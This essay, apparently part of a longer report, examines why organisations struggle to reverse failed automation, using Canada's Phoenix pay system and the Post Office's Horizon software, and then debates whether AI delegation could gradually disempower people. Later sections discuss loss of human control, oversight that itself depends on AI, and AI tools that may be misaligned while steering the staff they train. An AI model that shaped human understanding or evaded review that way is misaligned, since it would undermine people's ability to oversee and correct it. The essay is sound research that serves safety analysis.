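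Canada's Phoenix pay system cost C$937.5 million in 2024–25, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)*. Only about C$166 million went to regular operations. The rest included C$316 million for extra capacity, such as satellite offices, and C$146 million for additional pay work in the departments. Canada brought people back to supply Phoenix with data and correct its mistakes, so it now pays for both the automation and much of the labour that the automation was meant to save. A senior official put the total cost of fixing the pay problems at more than C$5.1 billion, as Duggan (2025) reported in *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*.

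The results are still poor. In 2024–25, 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The backlog of late transactions had fallen from a peak of 447,080 to 233,653 by September 2025, but two-thirds of the remaining transactions were more than a year old. The government prefers to count everything waiting at the Pay Centre. By that measure, the queue in March 2026 was 65% below its peak, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

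The planned replacement is another automated system, Dayforce. The preliminary cost estimate is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the switch. The first three departments are due to move in 2027 and the last by March 2031, 15 years after Phoenix began. On that schedule, Phoenix was still paying the whole federal public service in late 2026.

The government had planned to finish in 2034 but shortened the schedule, partly to avoid the cost of running two pay systems for so long. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test Dayforce, train staff and clear old errors. Rushing was one of the things that went wrong with Phoenix. However, the government will introduce Dayforce in stages and keep Phoenix running until everyone has moved. Gartner had recommended a similar approach for launching Phoenix.

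The costs of Phoenix may become harder to track. By October 2026, the Treasury Board had recommended that the government stop reporting them publicly, according to the union PSAC's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*.

### Horizon: the prosecutions ended and the software stayed

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices and were liable for money missing from their branches. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu has supplied since 1999, records transactions and works out how much cash each branch should have. Its faults made it look as if money had gone missing. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Newswav's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*.

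The magazine Computer Weekly exposed the problem in 2009. Ten years later a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon, which the Post Office had replaced in 2010, was "not remotely robust", a finding listed in the chronology in Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*. He considered the version introduced in 2017 much more robust, which helps explain why the Post Office felt able to keep it.

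By the time of the judgment, the Post Office had also stopped its prosecutions. Horizon had produced false shortfalls, which people treated as proof of theft. They could stop doing that without replacing the system, so most of the harm could end while Horizon stayed in use. However, Fujitsu's contract still obliged it to support prosecutions until the Post Office agreed an extension in November 2024.

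Horizon still had problems after the prosecutions ended. In a 2024 survey for the public inquiry into the scandal, many subpostmasters reported unexplained discrepancies. But because the prosecutions had ended, the Post Office had less to gain from getting rid of Horizon in 2020 than in 2005.

The Post Office also had a great deal to lose by replacing Horizon. Its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a procurement notice, describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. The Post Office wrote that the code was outdated and hard to change, and that no product on the market could do all five jobs without significant development. Changing supplier would disrupt branches, complicate data transfer and risk losing know-how.

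The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties. UK procurement rules let a public body extend a contract in this way, without a new competition, only if changing supplier is impossible for technical or economic reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or substantial duplication of costs. The notice closely follows the wording of that test, but its description of the software is still plausible.

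The notice does not discuss going back to paper. Subpostmasters balanced their books by hand before Horizon, and some could probably do so again. Even if all of them could, paper would be a poor fallback because it no longer fits the services that branches offer. For example, a clerk with a ledger cannot check whether a customer has enough in the bank to withdraw £200.

### A replacement that failed, and another on the way

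In 2021 the Post Office announced that it would stop using Horizon. It set out to build its own replacement, called New Branch IT, but by October 2023 the project was seriously late. The Post Office scrapped it in 2024, which kept Horizon in use for longer.

Fujitsu's contract was due to end in March 2025. The Post Office extended it by a year for £63 million, a third of it for upgrades to the ageing software. In November 2025 the Post Office published a second notice extending it to March 2027 for another £41 million, and said it might need a further 6 to 12 months. The agreement was originally worth about £847 million, and its total value with the two extensions was £2.48 billion.

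Meanwhile, the Post Office offered outside suppliers a £322.8 million, five-year contract and a £169.2 million, 12-year contract for till software, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. Accenture won the first. The second was still unsigned on 17 June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026), but OneView Commerce signed it that summer. Escher will supply software for setting up new products. Accenture is taking over the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu while it builds the core of the new system, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, so Horizon may outlast Fujitsu's contract. Branches were still using it in late 2026.

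The handover to Accenture seems to conflict with the Post Office's claim, made in both notices, that it could not simply hand Horizon to another supplier. Time and staff probably explain the difference. When the Post Office agreed the first extension, Fujitsu's contract had four months left. Accenture has longer, and the Post Office planned to transfer "key people" and their knowledge from Fujitsu, according to its *Horizon replacement programme supplier decision update*. An exit that is impossible in four months may be feasible in eighteen, so an organisation that delays planning its exit makes leaving harder.

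Compensation is also unfinished. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the schemes by the end of the year, as the Morning Star reported in *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

### Exposure and legal defeat were not enough

Even years of intense exposure are not enough to get a system withdrawn. Jordan's cash aid algorithm stayed in use despite a public campaign, and Phoenix and Horizon stayed in use despite far more exposure. Phoenix's victims could see the errors in their own pay, and unions, journalists and the Auditor General supported them. Horizon was the subject of press coverage from 2009, a public inquiry and a hit television drama.

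The evidence on legal defeat is weaker. The subpostmasters won a case about their contracts and Horizon's reliability, but the judge did not order the Post Office to stop using the software. Horizon shows that an owner can lose in court and keep its system, but not that it could have defied a ban like the one in Arkansas. A judge might well have hesitated to ban software that thousands of branches needed in order to open.

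Exposure and the law still led to overturned convictions and compensation in Britain, and to extra staff and a replacement programme in Canada. But they did not give either owner another way to pay its employees or serve its customers.

Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were "much easier to abandon" than algorithms built into larger systems. Removing an embedded algorithm can have what they call a "domino effect", because everything that relies on it has to change too. But their 40 cases could not show whether chatbots were easier to drop because they stood alone or because they were more visible.

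The harm from the Phoenix payroll system was at least as visible to its victims as the harm from Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, but the government could not switch Phoenix off without another way to pay its employees. Although this is only one case, it suggests that dependence can keep a system in use even when everyone can see the harm.

Phoenix and other parts of the government also depended on each other. The tax agency had to deal with incorrect tax slips from Phoenix, while Phoenix relied on data from the departments. In a sample of transactions from 2024–25, data entry caused about two-thirds of the pay errors. Many of these errors would have happened without Phoenix, because people would have calculated pay from the same bad data. Dayforce is meant to replace 30 separate HR systems as well as Phoenix, which is one reason it is so expensive.

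Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners minimize dependencies and budget for a backup plan. That is good advice before a launch, but too late for an owner that has already connected everything.

### Sunk costs, exit costs and when reversal pays

By 2018 Canada had spent C$309 million on the original pay project. The decision to leave a system should take into account exit costs, such as rehiring advisers or reconnecting other systems, but not money already spent, which is a sunk cost.

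People easily confuse sunk costs with exit costs. In both of its notices, the Post Office warns that changing supplier would create "sunk costs", such as paying for two systems at once and managing the transition. These were exit costs, because the Post Office had not yet incurred them and could avoid them by staying with its supplier. They were a legitimate reason for caution, but the roughly £2 billion already committed to Horizon was not.

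A simple rule compares the harm that a reversal would avoid with what it would cost. Reversal pays when

*H* × *T* > *R* + (*m* − *a*) × *T* + *D*

*H* is the harm avoided each year, and *T* is the number of years. *R* is the one-off cost of restoring the human process, including recruitment and training. The yearly cost is *m* for manual work and *a* for automated work. *D* is the cost of adjusting the systems that depend on the automated one. None of these terms includes sunk costs.

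Suppose a faulty system causes £10 million of harm a year, and doing the work by hand costs £3 million more a year. The table shows three invented versions of this case, in millions of pounds.

| | Few dependencies, 5 years | Many dependencies, 5 years | Many dependencies, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, *H* × *T* | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Restoring the human process, *R* | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra cost of manual work, (*m* − *a*) × *T* | 15 | 15 | 45 |
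| Dependent systems, *D* | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Total cost of reversal | 21 | 60 | 90 |
| Does reversal pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

The system is equally harmful in the first two columns, but only the first owner should reverse the automation. A scandal can force an owner to take *H* seriously, but it doesn't reduce *R* or *D*.

The third column shows how much depends on *T*. With many dependencies, reversal breaks even after 45 / (10 − 3), or about 6.4 years. If the owner expects a replacement within two years, it should wait. But if the replacement is repeatedly delayed, the owner can make the same reasonable choice every year and still be worse off after fifteen years than if it had reversed at the start. Something like this may have happened in Canada and Britain. In 2018 Canadian officials expected to stabilise Phoenix in about five years, and the Post Office expected New Branch IT to be ready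 before Fujitsu's contract ran out. An owner deciding whether to wait should probably look at how late similar projects have been, rather than the date in its own plan.

The rule also gives a rough limit on what Canada could have spent on going back. The Auditor General of Canada found Phoenix less efficient and more costly than the old system, so *m* − *a* was probably negative, meaning that reversal would have saved money every year. Unplanned costs of C$336 million a year over five years come to about C$1.7 billion. If the government could have restored the old process and adjusted everything else for less than that, reversal would have been worthwhile even without counting employees' distress. This estimate favours reversal, since the extra costs would not have stopped at once and somebody would still have had to correct the old errors. But the government does not seem to have published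 any estimate of *R* and *D*, so it is hard to say whether carrying on was the right decision.

Several things can distort the result. An owner may count only the harm it has to pay for, and for years the Post Office bore little of the harm that Horizon did to subpostmasters. Some harms, such as a wrongful conviction, are also very hard to value in money. If a cheap repair would remove most of the harm, *H* should include only what would remain, or the rule will favour reversal too much. *R* and *D* also tend to rise over time as staff lose their skills and other systems come to rely on the output, so the best time to reverse is often before the evidence is complete.

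### Arthur's theory of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when exit costs keep people using a system they would not choose if they were starting over. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how it arises in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies have what economists call increasing returns. They become more useful as more people adopt them, because users learn from one another, suppliers improve the product and other products are made to fit it.

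Arthur imagined people arriving in random order and choosing between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and the others prefer B. Suppose those who prefer B value its features at 10 points more than A's, and each existing user adds half a point to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. Everyone chooses A from then on, so which technology wins can depend on who happened to arrive first.

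The winning technology can also be the worse one. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 point for every ten people who adopt it. B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 points for every ten. Everyone chooses A, because it is better at the moment they choose. But after 50 adoptions each, B would be worth 19 to the next user and A would be worth 15.

Arthur's theory of increasing returns only partly fits Phoenix and Horizon. It describes many people choosing separately, whereas Canada chose one system for 101 departments at once. But increasing returns can also build up inside an organisation. Each service the Post Office added to Horizon made the software more useful and more expensive to leave.

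### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with bad technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten a much faster layout designed by August Dvorak. They pointed out that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a US Navy study in which Dvorak seems to have been involved, and that a more careful test in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists.

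Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people fail to take a better option that was known and affordable at the time. Only the third involves a mistake that somebody could have avoided. They thought it was rare, because anyone who can see that another technology will be better can make money from the switch. Its owner could, for example, give it away to the first 50 users and charge later ones.

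They also insisted on counting the cost of switching. If leaving a bad system costs more than it saves, staying is efficient, however much people regret choosing it. The rule above gives the same result, and in the second column of the table the owner is right to stay.

By their standard, the launch of Phoenix looks like an avoidable mistake. The executives had warnings, and they could have delayed the launch and kept the old system running. The decision to keep Phoenix afterwards is harder to judge, because by then the exit costs were much higher. An avoidable mistake can leave staying as the best remaining choice, in which case both theories are partly right.

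Their optimism also depends on a market in which customers can switch. Public servants could not switch to a rival payroll company, and subpostmasters could not install a different till system, so no competitor could profit by winning them over one at a time. Harmful lock-in may well be rare among products that customers choose for themselves and still be fairly common among systems that an institution imposes.

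### Why organisations keep funding failing projects

Besides exit costs, organisations can also persist because, as psychologists have found, people give weight to money they have already lost. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should fund a plane when a competitor had just launched a better one. Among people told that the company had already spent 90% of the budget, 85% chose to finish the project. Among those asked only whether to invest the last million dollars, with no mention of the earlier spending, 17% said yes.

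People seem to commit more money to a failing choice when they made it themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division to fund, learned that it had done badly, and then had to divide another $20 million. They gave that division about $13 million on average. Students who learned that somebody else had made the first choice gave it about $9 million. The division's need for money was the same for both groups, so it does not explain the difference. Not every later experiment found this effect, and the students had nothing of their own at stake.

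There is also evidence from real organisations. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers could admit the losses without taking the blame for them. The pattern might have other explanations, since a bank in trouble may replace its managers and clean up its accounts at the same time. In *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed auditors of information systems and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects involved some persistence with a failing course.

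The Phoenix executives behaved much as this research would predict. They cut functions, cancelled the pilot and launched on schedule, and the Auditor General of Canada found that they cared more about the budget and timetable than about what the system needed to do. It is unclear whether past spending drove these decisions, because the executives may not have understood how serious the warnings were.

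The bank study suggests that a new leader might have stopped the executives running Phoenix. The department had three deputy ministers, its most senior officials, during the system's seven years of development, and a new government took office less than four months before the launch. These changes in leadership were not enough, because the deputy minister heard about the project only from those executives.

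## Would these conditions hold if AI took over gradually and everywhere?

Canada is still using Phoenix and the Post Office is still using Horizon, years after deciding to replace them, though each had only one system to replace. If thousands of institutions handed work to AI in small steps over the same few decades, many of them might want that work back at the same time. Nobody has reversed automation on that scale, and the cases so far involve single organisations, so applying them to a whole society is extrapolation.

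### The case that people would lose their hold on institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It would be enough for companies, governments and individuals to keep choosing AI because it was cheaper or better.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people now. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott companies. But institutions also have to take account of people because they cannot run without them. A company needs workers, and customers who earn wages. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without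 it.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, the power to strike and much of their power as customers. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like a government funded by oil. With automated police and armies, it would also need fewer people who might disobey an order. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human believers.

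Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a government tries to protect people from changes in the economy, the remedy can weaken them elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their wages. They can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax and winning over the public. A firm that keeps people in charge may also lose business to one that hands control to AI.

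This theory has some historical support, but nobody has observed the whole process. Oil states suggest that governments can become less accountable when they don't need taxpayers, but even those governments rely on human officials and police.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI does not by itself imply either. So whether a loss of influence is permanent depends partly on whether people can still reverse automation.

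### The case that slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but took decades.

A new AI method affects society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, however capable the method is. Factories gained little from electricity until owners rebuilt them around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms that predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. In August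 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep people in control by auditing and monitoring AI systems, making the systems' actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They don't expect people to approve every decision, because they think approval would turn into rubber-stamping, or organisations that required it would lose out to less careful competitors. More and more jobs would consist of controlling AI. Companies would do much of this work in their own interest because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and regulators would deal with the rest.

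The historical evidence for slow diffusion is strong, but the figures on generative AI are more than two years old. They are also averages, so some companies may have adopted it faster. Klarna said in early 2024, soon after launching its chatbot, that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice mistakes, but experts also retire in that time, which makes reversal harder. At the 10% yearly loss used earlier, fewer than 2 in 100 experts would remain after the 40 years that electricity took to spread. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the failure to modernise it is very expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Institutions that take decades to install a better system may take just as long to remove a bad one, because the same obstacles can slow both changes.

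### Replies and revisions

The AI Futures Project, which forecast very rapid progress in *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer apply. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's first effects could arrive gradually even if AI is unlike any earlier technology.

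In November 2025 both groups signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do is developed and in use within a decade. They had already conceded in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

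The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market, since economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI were growing. But he wanted extraordinary government action against dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered that governments should instead invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main concession that year was that governments had done little of this, and that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures had hobbled the US government. This matters for reversal too, because slow adoption helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

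The employment figures do not settle the argument, because both sides can expect good figures for years. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that their scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organise against technologies they fear, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives. The trend towards disempowerment might therefore split, stop or reverse. Nuclear power supports his point, because fears about local safety produced a backlash that severely limited it in many countries.

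Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think AI would weaken it, for example by helping states predict and prevent protests. Jedlička is right that people could act before states had such powers. But he offers his historical examples mainly as analogies, and his list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in. Conflict makes the future harder to predict without necessarily making reversal more likely.

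The two camps may disagree less about how much people will delegate to AI than about whether people will stay in control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to handle even most of a chief executive's decisions. If that reading is right, the optimistic view also involves gradual delegation on a huge scale, and depends on people still being able to supervise the result.

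### Exposure when nothing dramatic goes wrong

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how researchers judged fish stocks against those they had known at the start of their careers. Each generation saw a modest decline from what it considered normal and overlooked the much larger decline before that. Pauly called this "shifting baselines".

Something similar could happen with delegation. Suppose people decide every case in a benefits office, and their share then falls by 4 percentage points a year. After 20 years they decide only 20% of cases, but if each manager stays for five years, none sees the share fall by more than 20 points. This is extrapolation, though there is a little evidence for it from AccComp, where some accountants had arrived at about the same time as the software and so had never known the work without it.

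Harm can also be too diffuse to blame on anyone, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. When a fault causes a vehicle to crash, people can fairly easily blame the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people in armed forces might likewise not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

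The best counterargument is that small failures teach people what to fix. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers for the stock market. Narayanan and Kapoor, as summarised by Thompson, see a broader pattern in industries such as meatpacking and coal mining, where early chaos led to safety rules. If thousands of institutions used AI, some would fail in public every week, and the others could learn from them without failing first.

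This is convincing for AI that makes visible mistakes. But AccComp's program almost never made any, so nobody noticed how much the accountants had forgotten. People may likewise lose influence gradually without any incident for a journalist to report.

Regular measurement might be a better safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. If the benefits office published the share of decisions its staff made each year, a new manager could see the whole decline from 100%.

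### Law without a single decision to challenge

If people delegate to AI gradually, a court may lack the identifiable decision and injured claimant it normally needs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests one way this could happen. It argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well.

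In a public office, for example, a caseworker might draft every ruling with an assistant and still sign each one. A claimant could challenge one ruling, but would find it hard to show that the assistant had slowly made the whole office stricter. The law could also become so complex that people needed AI to understand it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. They would then depend on AI even to challenge its use in court.

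A legislature can act without waiting for someone who has been harmed to sue. Many of the facial recognition bans in Redden and colleagues' collection came before any known local use. US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as when they revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise. New rules could require institutions to keep enough people who can do the work, which would fill the gap that the benefits cases revealed.

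Governments have these powers, but it is unclear whether they would use them against AI systems that their own departments needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and countries without limits may gain an advantage over countries that have them.

The history of safety regulation is more encouraging. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in many industries cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They see no obvious reason for countries to race to do the same, because a country that tolerates unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. That argument applies better to accidents than to delegation, since a country that delegates more to AI might gain an economic or military advantage long before it feels any harm.

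### Expertise that disappears in advance

In most of the cases above, people lost their skills or jobs after a machine took over. The loss could also begin earlier, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage then gives hospitals a reason to buy the AI. If expectations can shrink a profession, a country could lose expertise to a technology that later turns out to work less well than expected.

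The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because AI may explain only part of the recent fall in employment among young workers in the US occupations most exposed to it.

The optimistic answer is that people will move into supervising AI and stay close to the work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, who studies truck drivers, on how much drivers do besides driving, such as inspecting the truck, securing the load, making repairs and dealing with customers. Automating motorway driving would leave many of them in the trade. Retraining might also be quicker with AI, since people in the fractions experiment who had asked AI for hints later did about as well without it as people who had never used it.

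But supervising a task doesn't necessarily preserve the skill of doing it. AccComp's accountants were still responsible for the program's output, but over the years they stopped following how it worked. A truck driver who spends ten years dealing with customers, without practising motorway driving, may be no better at it by the end. Expertise would probably survive best where people kept doing a substantial share of the automated task themselves, and employers would have to pay for that work.

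### Procedures that never had a manual version

AccComp could rebuild its manual process because it had used one before automation. Many AI workflows will be automated from the start, so they will have no old procedure to restore.

The history of electricity suggests that this could apply especially to the most valuable uses. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned the building, the jobs and the training, and the same redesign removed the old way of working. If AI follows that pattern, organisations will profit most where they have changed so much that people can no longer take the work back. An insurer whose AI adjusts millions of prices every hour could not hand that task to clerks, however many it hired. To reverse the automation, it would have to design a simpler product that people could price.

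AI could also make procedures easier to restore. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that staff have never written it down. Automating the work requires drawing that knowledge out, and an AI system could record it in the process, which might give some offices their first complete manual. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want AI to do, and a human replacement could use good specifications to learn what the work has to achieve.

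Much of this depends on whether the instructions are practical for people to use. An accurate record of how a machine handles a case could run to thousands of steps, which no clerk would follow. None of the cases above tested whether staff can run an office from an AI-written manual, but an employer could find out by having staff try it for a day.

### Exit costs when everyone is connected

How hard it is for an institution to abandon automation depends partly on what other institutions have done. Asahi could take paper orders because Japanese shops and restaurants still had fax machines. An insurer that received every claim from AI agents working for hospitals, garages and banks could hire excellent clerks and still be unable to process claims by hand if nobody at those institutions could send them a form.

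Widespread use of the same model adds another risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could infect huge numbers of them. If thousands of institutions relied on one AI model, a serious flaw in it could give them all a reason to reverse their automation at once.

Modular design could keep these costs down. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend control methods such as giving each system access only to what it needs and making its actions reversible, which should also make the system easier to remove. Modular design is much cheaper to adopt at the start than later, as the Post Office discovered with a system that combines five services.

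AI agents might be easier to remove than older software. An agent that uses the same screens and forms as people leaves those screens and forms in place, so a clerk could take over at the same point. That advantage would last only until organisations connected the agents directly, which they have reason to do because it would be faster and save money. The drawback would appear only if they wanted to go back.

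Connected institutions could also make it easier to stop using AI by stopping together, since they could all bring back the same forms. But they would then all need staff at the same time.

### A hundred institutions and a thousand specialists

Suppose 100 institutions have automated the same kind of work, and each would need 50 specialists to return it to people. Together they need 5,000 specialists. If only 1,000 remain, 20 institutions can reverse the automation at the same time. The other 80 cannot, even if they have a court order, a good manual and plenty of money. Waiting does not help, because the first 20 need to keep their specialists.

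Each of the 100 institutions could honestly tell an inspector that it could recruit 50 people from a pool of 1,000. Together they would need 5,000, so a regulator that checked each plan separately would miss the shortage. The 20 institutions that succeeded would probably be those that could pay the most, which might not be those where automation had done the most harm.

The result depends heavily on how much work the institutions want back and how they do it.

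| Assumption | Specialists each institution needs | Institutions that can reverse at once |
|---|---|---|
| People take back all the work by hand | 50 | 20 |
| Half the work is not worth restoring | 25 | 40 |
| AI tools make each specialist five times as productive | 10 | 100 |

Robodebt is a reason to take the middle row seriously, because much of what the system did was not worth doing at all.

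Training can close the gap, but how quickly depends on the number of teachers. Suppose training takes four years and each specialist can teach one recruit at a time. Ignoring retirements, the pool grows to 2,000 after four years, 4,000 after eight and 8,000 after twelve, so the institutions wait twelve years for enough people. If each specialist can teach four recruits at once, they have 5,000 after four years.

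These numbers are invented, and there is little real evidence on simultaneous reversal. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all dropped their exam algorithms in the same month, but their teachers had already submitted grades, so none of them had to compete for staff. Ford hired its 350 veterans over three years, and there is no sign that every other carmaker was trying to do the same. Neither case shows what happens when a whole industry needs the same people within a few months.

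### When the AI works well

Most of the reversals in the earlier sections followed bad results, but AccComp dropped a program that worked very well, and the Dutch court ruled against SyRI on privacy grounds.

If AI becomes highly capable, poor performance might no longer be a reason to reverse automation. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect companies to reject AI that makes costly errors, but that protection weakens as AI improves.

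In the earlier example of the rule for when reversal pays, the system caused £10 million of harm a year, and manual work cost an extra £3 million. Suppose better AI cuts the harm to £1 million and raises the extra cost of manual work to £8 million. Returning to manual work would then lose £7 million a year, before any spending on recruitment or dependent systems. The total loss would grow over a longer time horizon.

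That sum leaves out the harm that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of human influence, because it falls on society as a whole. Suppose this loss could be priced, and that 100 such institutions together cost the public £1 billion a year in lost influence. An institution that reversed its automation would reduce that harm by £10 million at a net cost of £7 million, so society would gain. But if all 100 institutions shared the benefit equally, the one that reversed would receive only £100,000 of it. Each would therefore have a reason to stay automated and hope that the others reversed.

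In principle, regulation can solve this kind of problem by making every institution bear the harm it causes. Factory inspectors can count injuries, but there is no accepted way to measure lost influence. A government would also have to ask people to accept worse or more expensive services to protect influence they might not miss.

People sometimes give up useful technology on principle. Several cities banned facial recognition because of concerns about privacy and bias, although some police wanted to use it. But police still had other ways to identify suspects, so those bans probably sacrificed little. There is no clear case of a society accepting large losses to give up highly effective automation because it wanted people to stay in charge.

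### Using AI to leave AI

AI could also make a reversal much easier. It could search old files for forgotten rules, write manuals, train recruits and help with the backlog while they learn. AccComp's accountants had a simple version of this help when they checked their own calculations against their old program's results. Current AI could presumably help far more, especially where few experts remain.

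The return to human control would then depend on AI. In the last row of the table, all 100 institutions can reverse automation, but the 1,000 specialists supply only a fifth of the work that 5,000 people would have done by hand. The specialists might still make all the important decisions, or they might approve whatever the tools recommended because each had five times as many cases.

The tools could also share the fault that caused the reversal, particularly if they used the same model. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree, in a joint statement, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend. They advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. An AI that writes the manual and trains the recruits has a lot of influence over what they think the job is, and recruits with no experience would struggle to spot its mistakes.

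Kulveit and colleagues think AI could help protect people's influence, for example by acting as delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with faster systems. They also warn that human review of AI decisions may depend on more AI. Both outcomes seem plausible, but no past reversal involved AI capable enough to test either.

Using AI to help reverse automation is less worrying if the help is temporary, and an institution can test whether it is. It could use AI from a different supplier to prepare the manual and train the staff, then switch that AI off for a few weeks while the staff handle ordinary cases. If they can cope, the reversal no longer depends on AI. Otherwise, the institution has so far only replaced one automated system with another.
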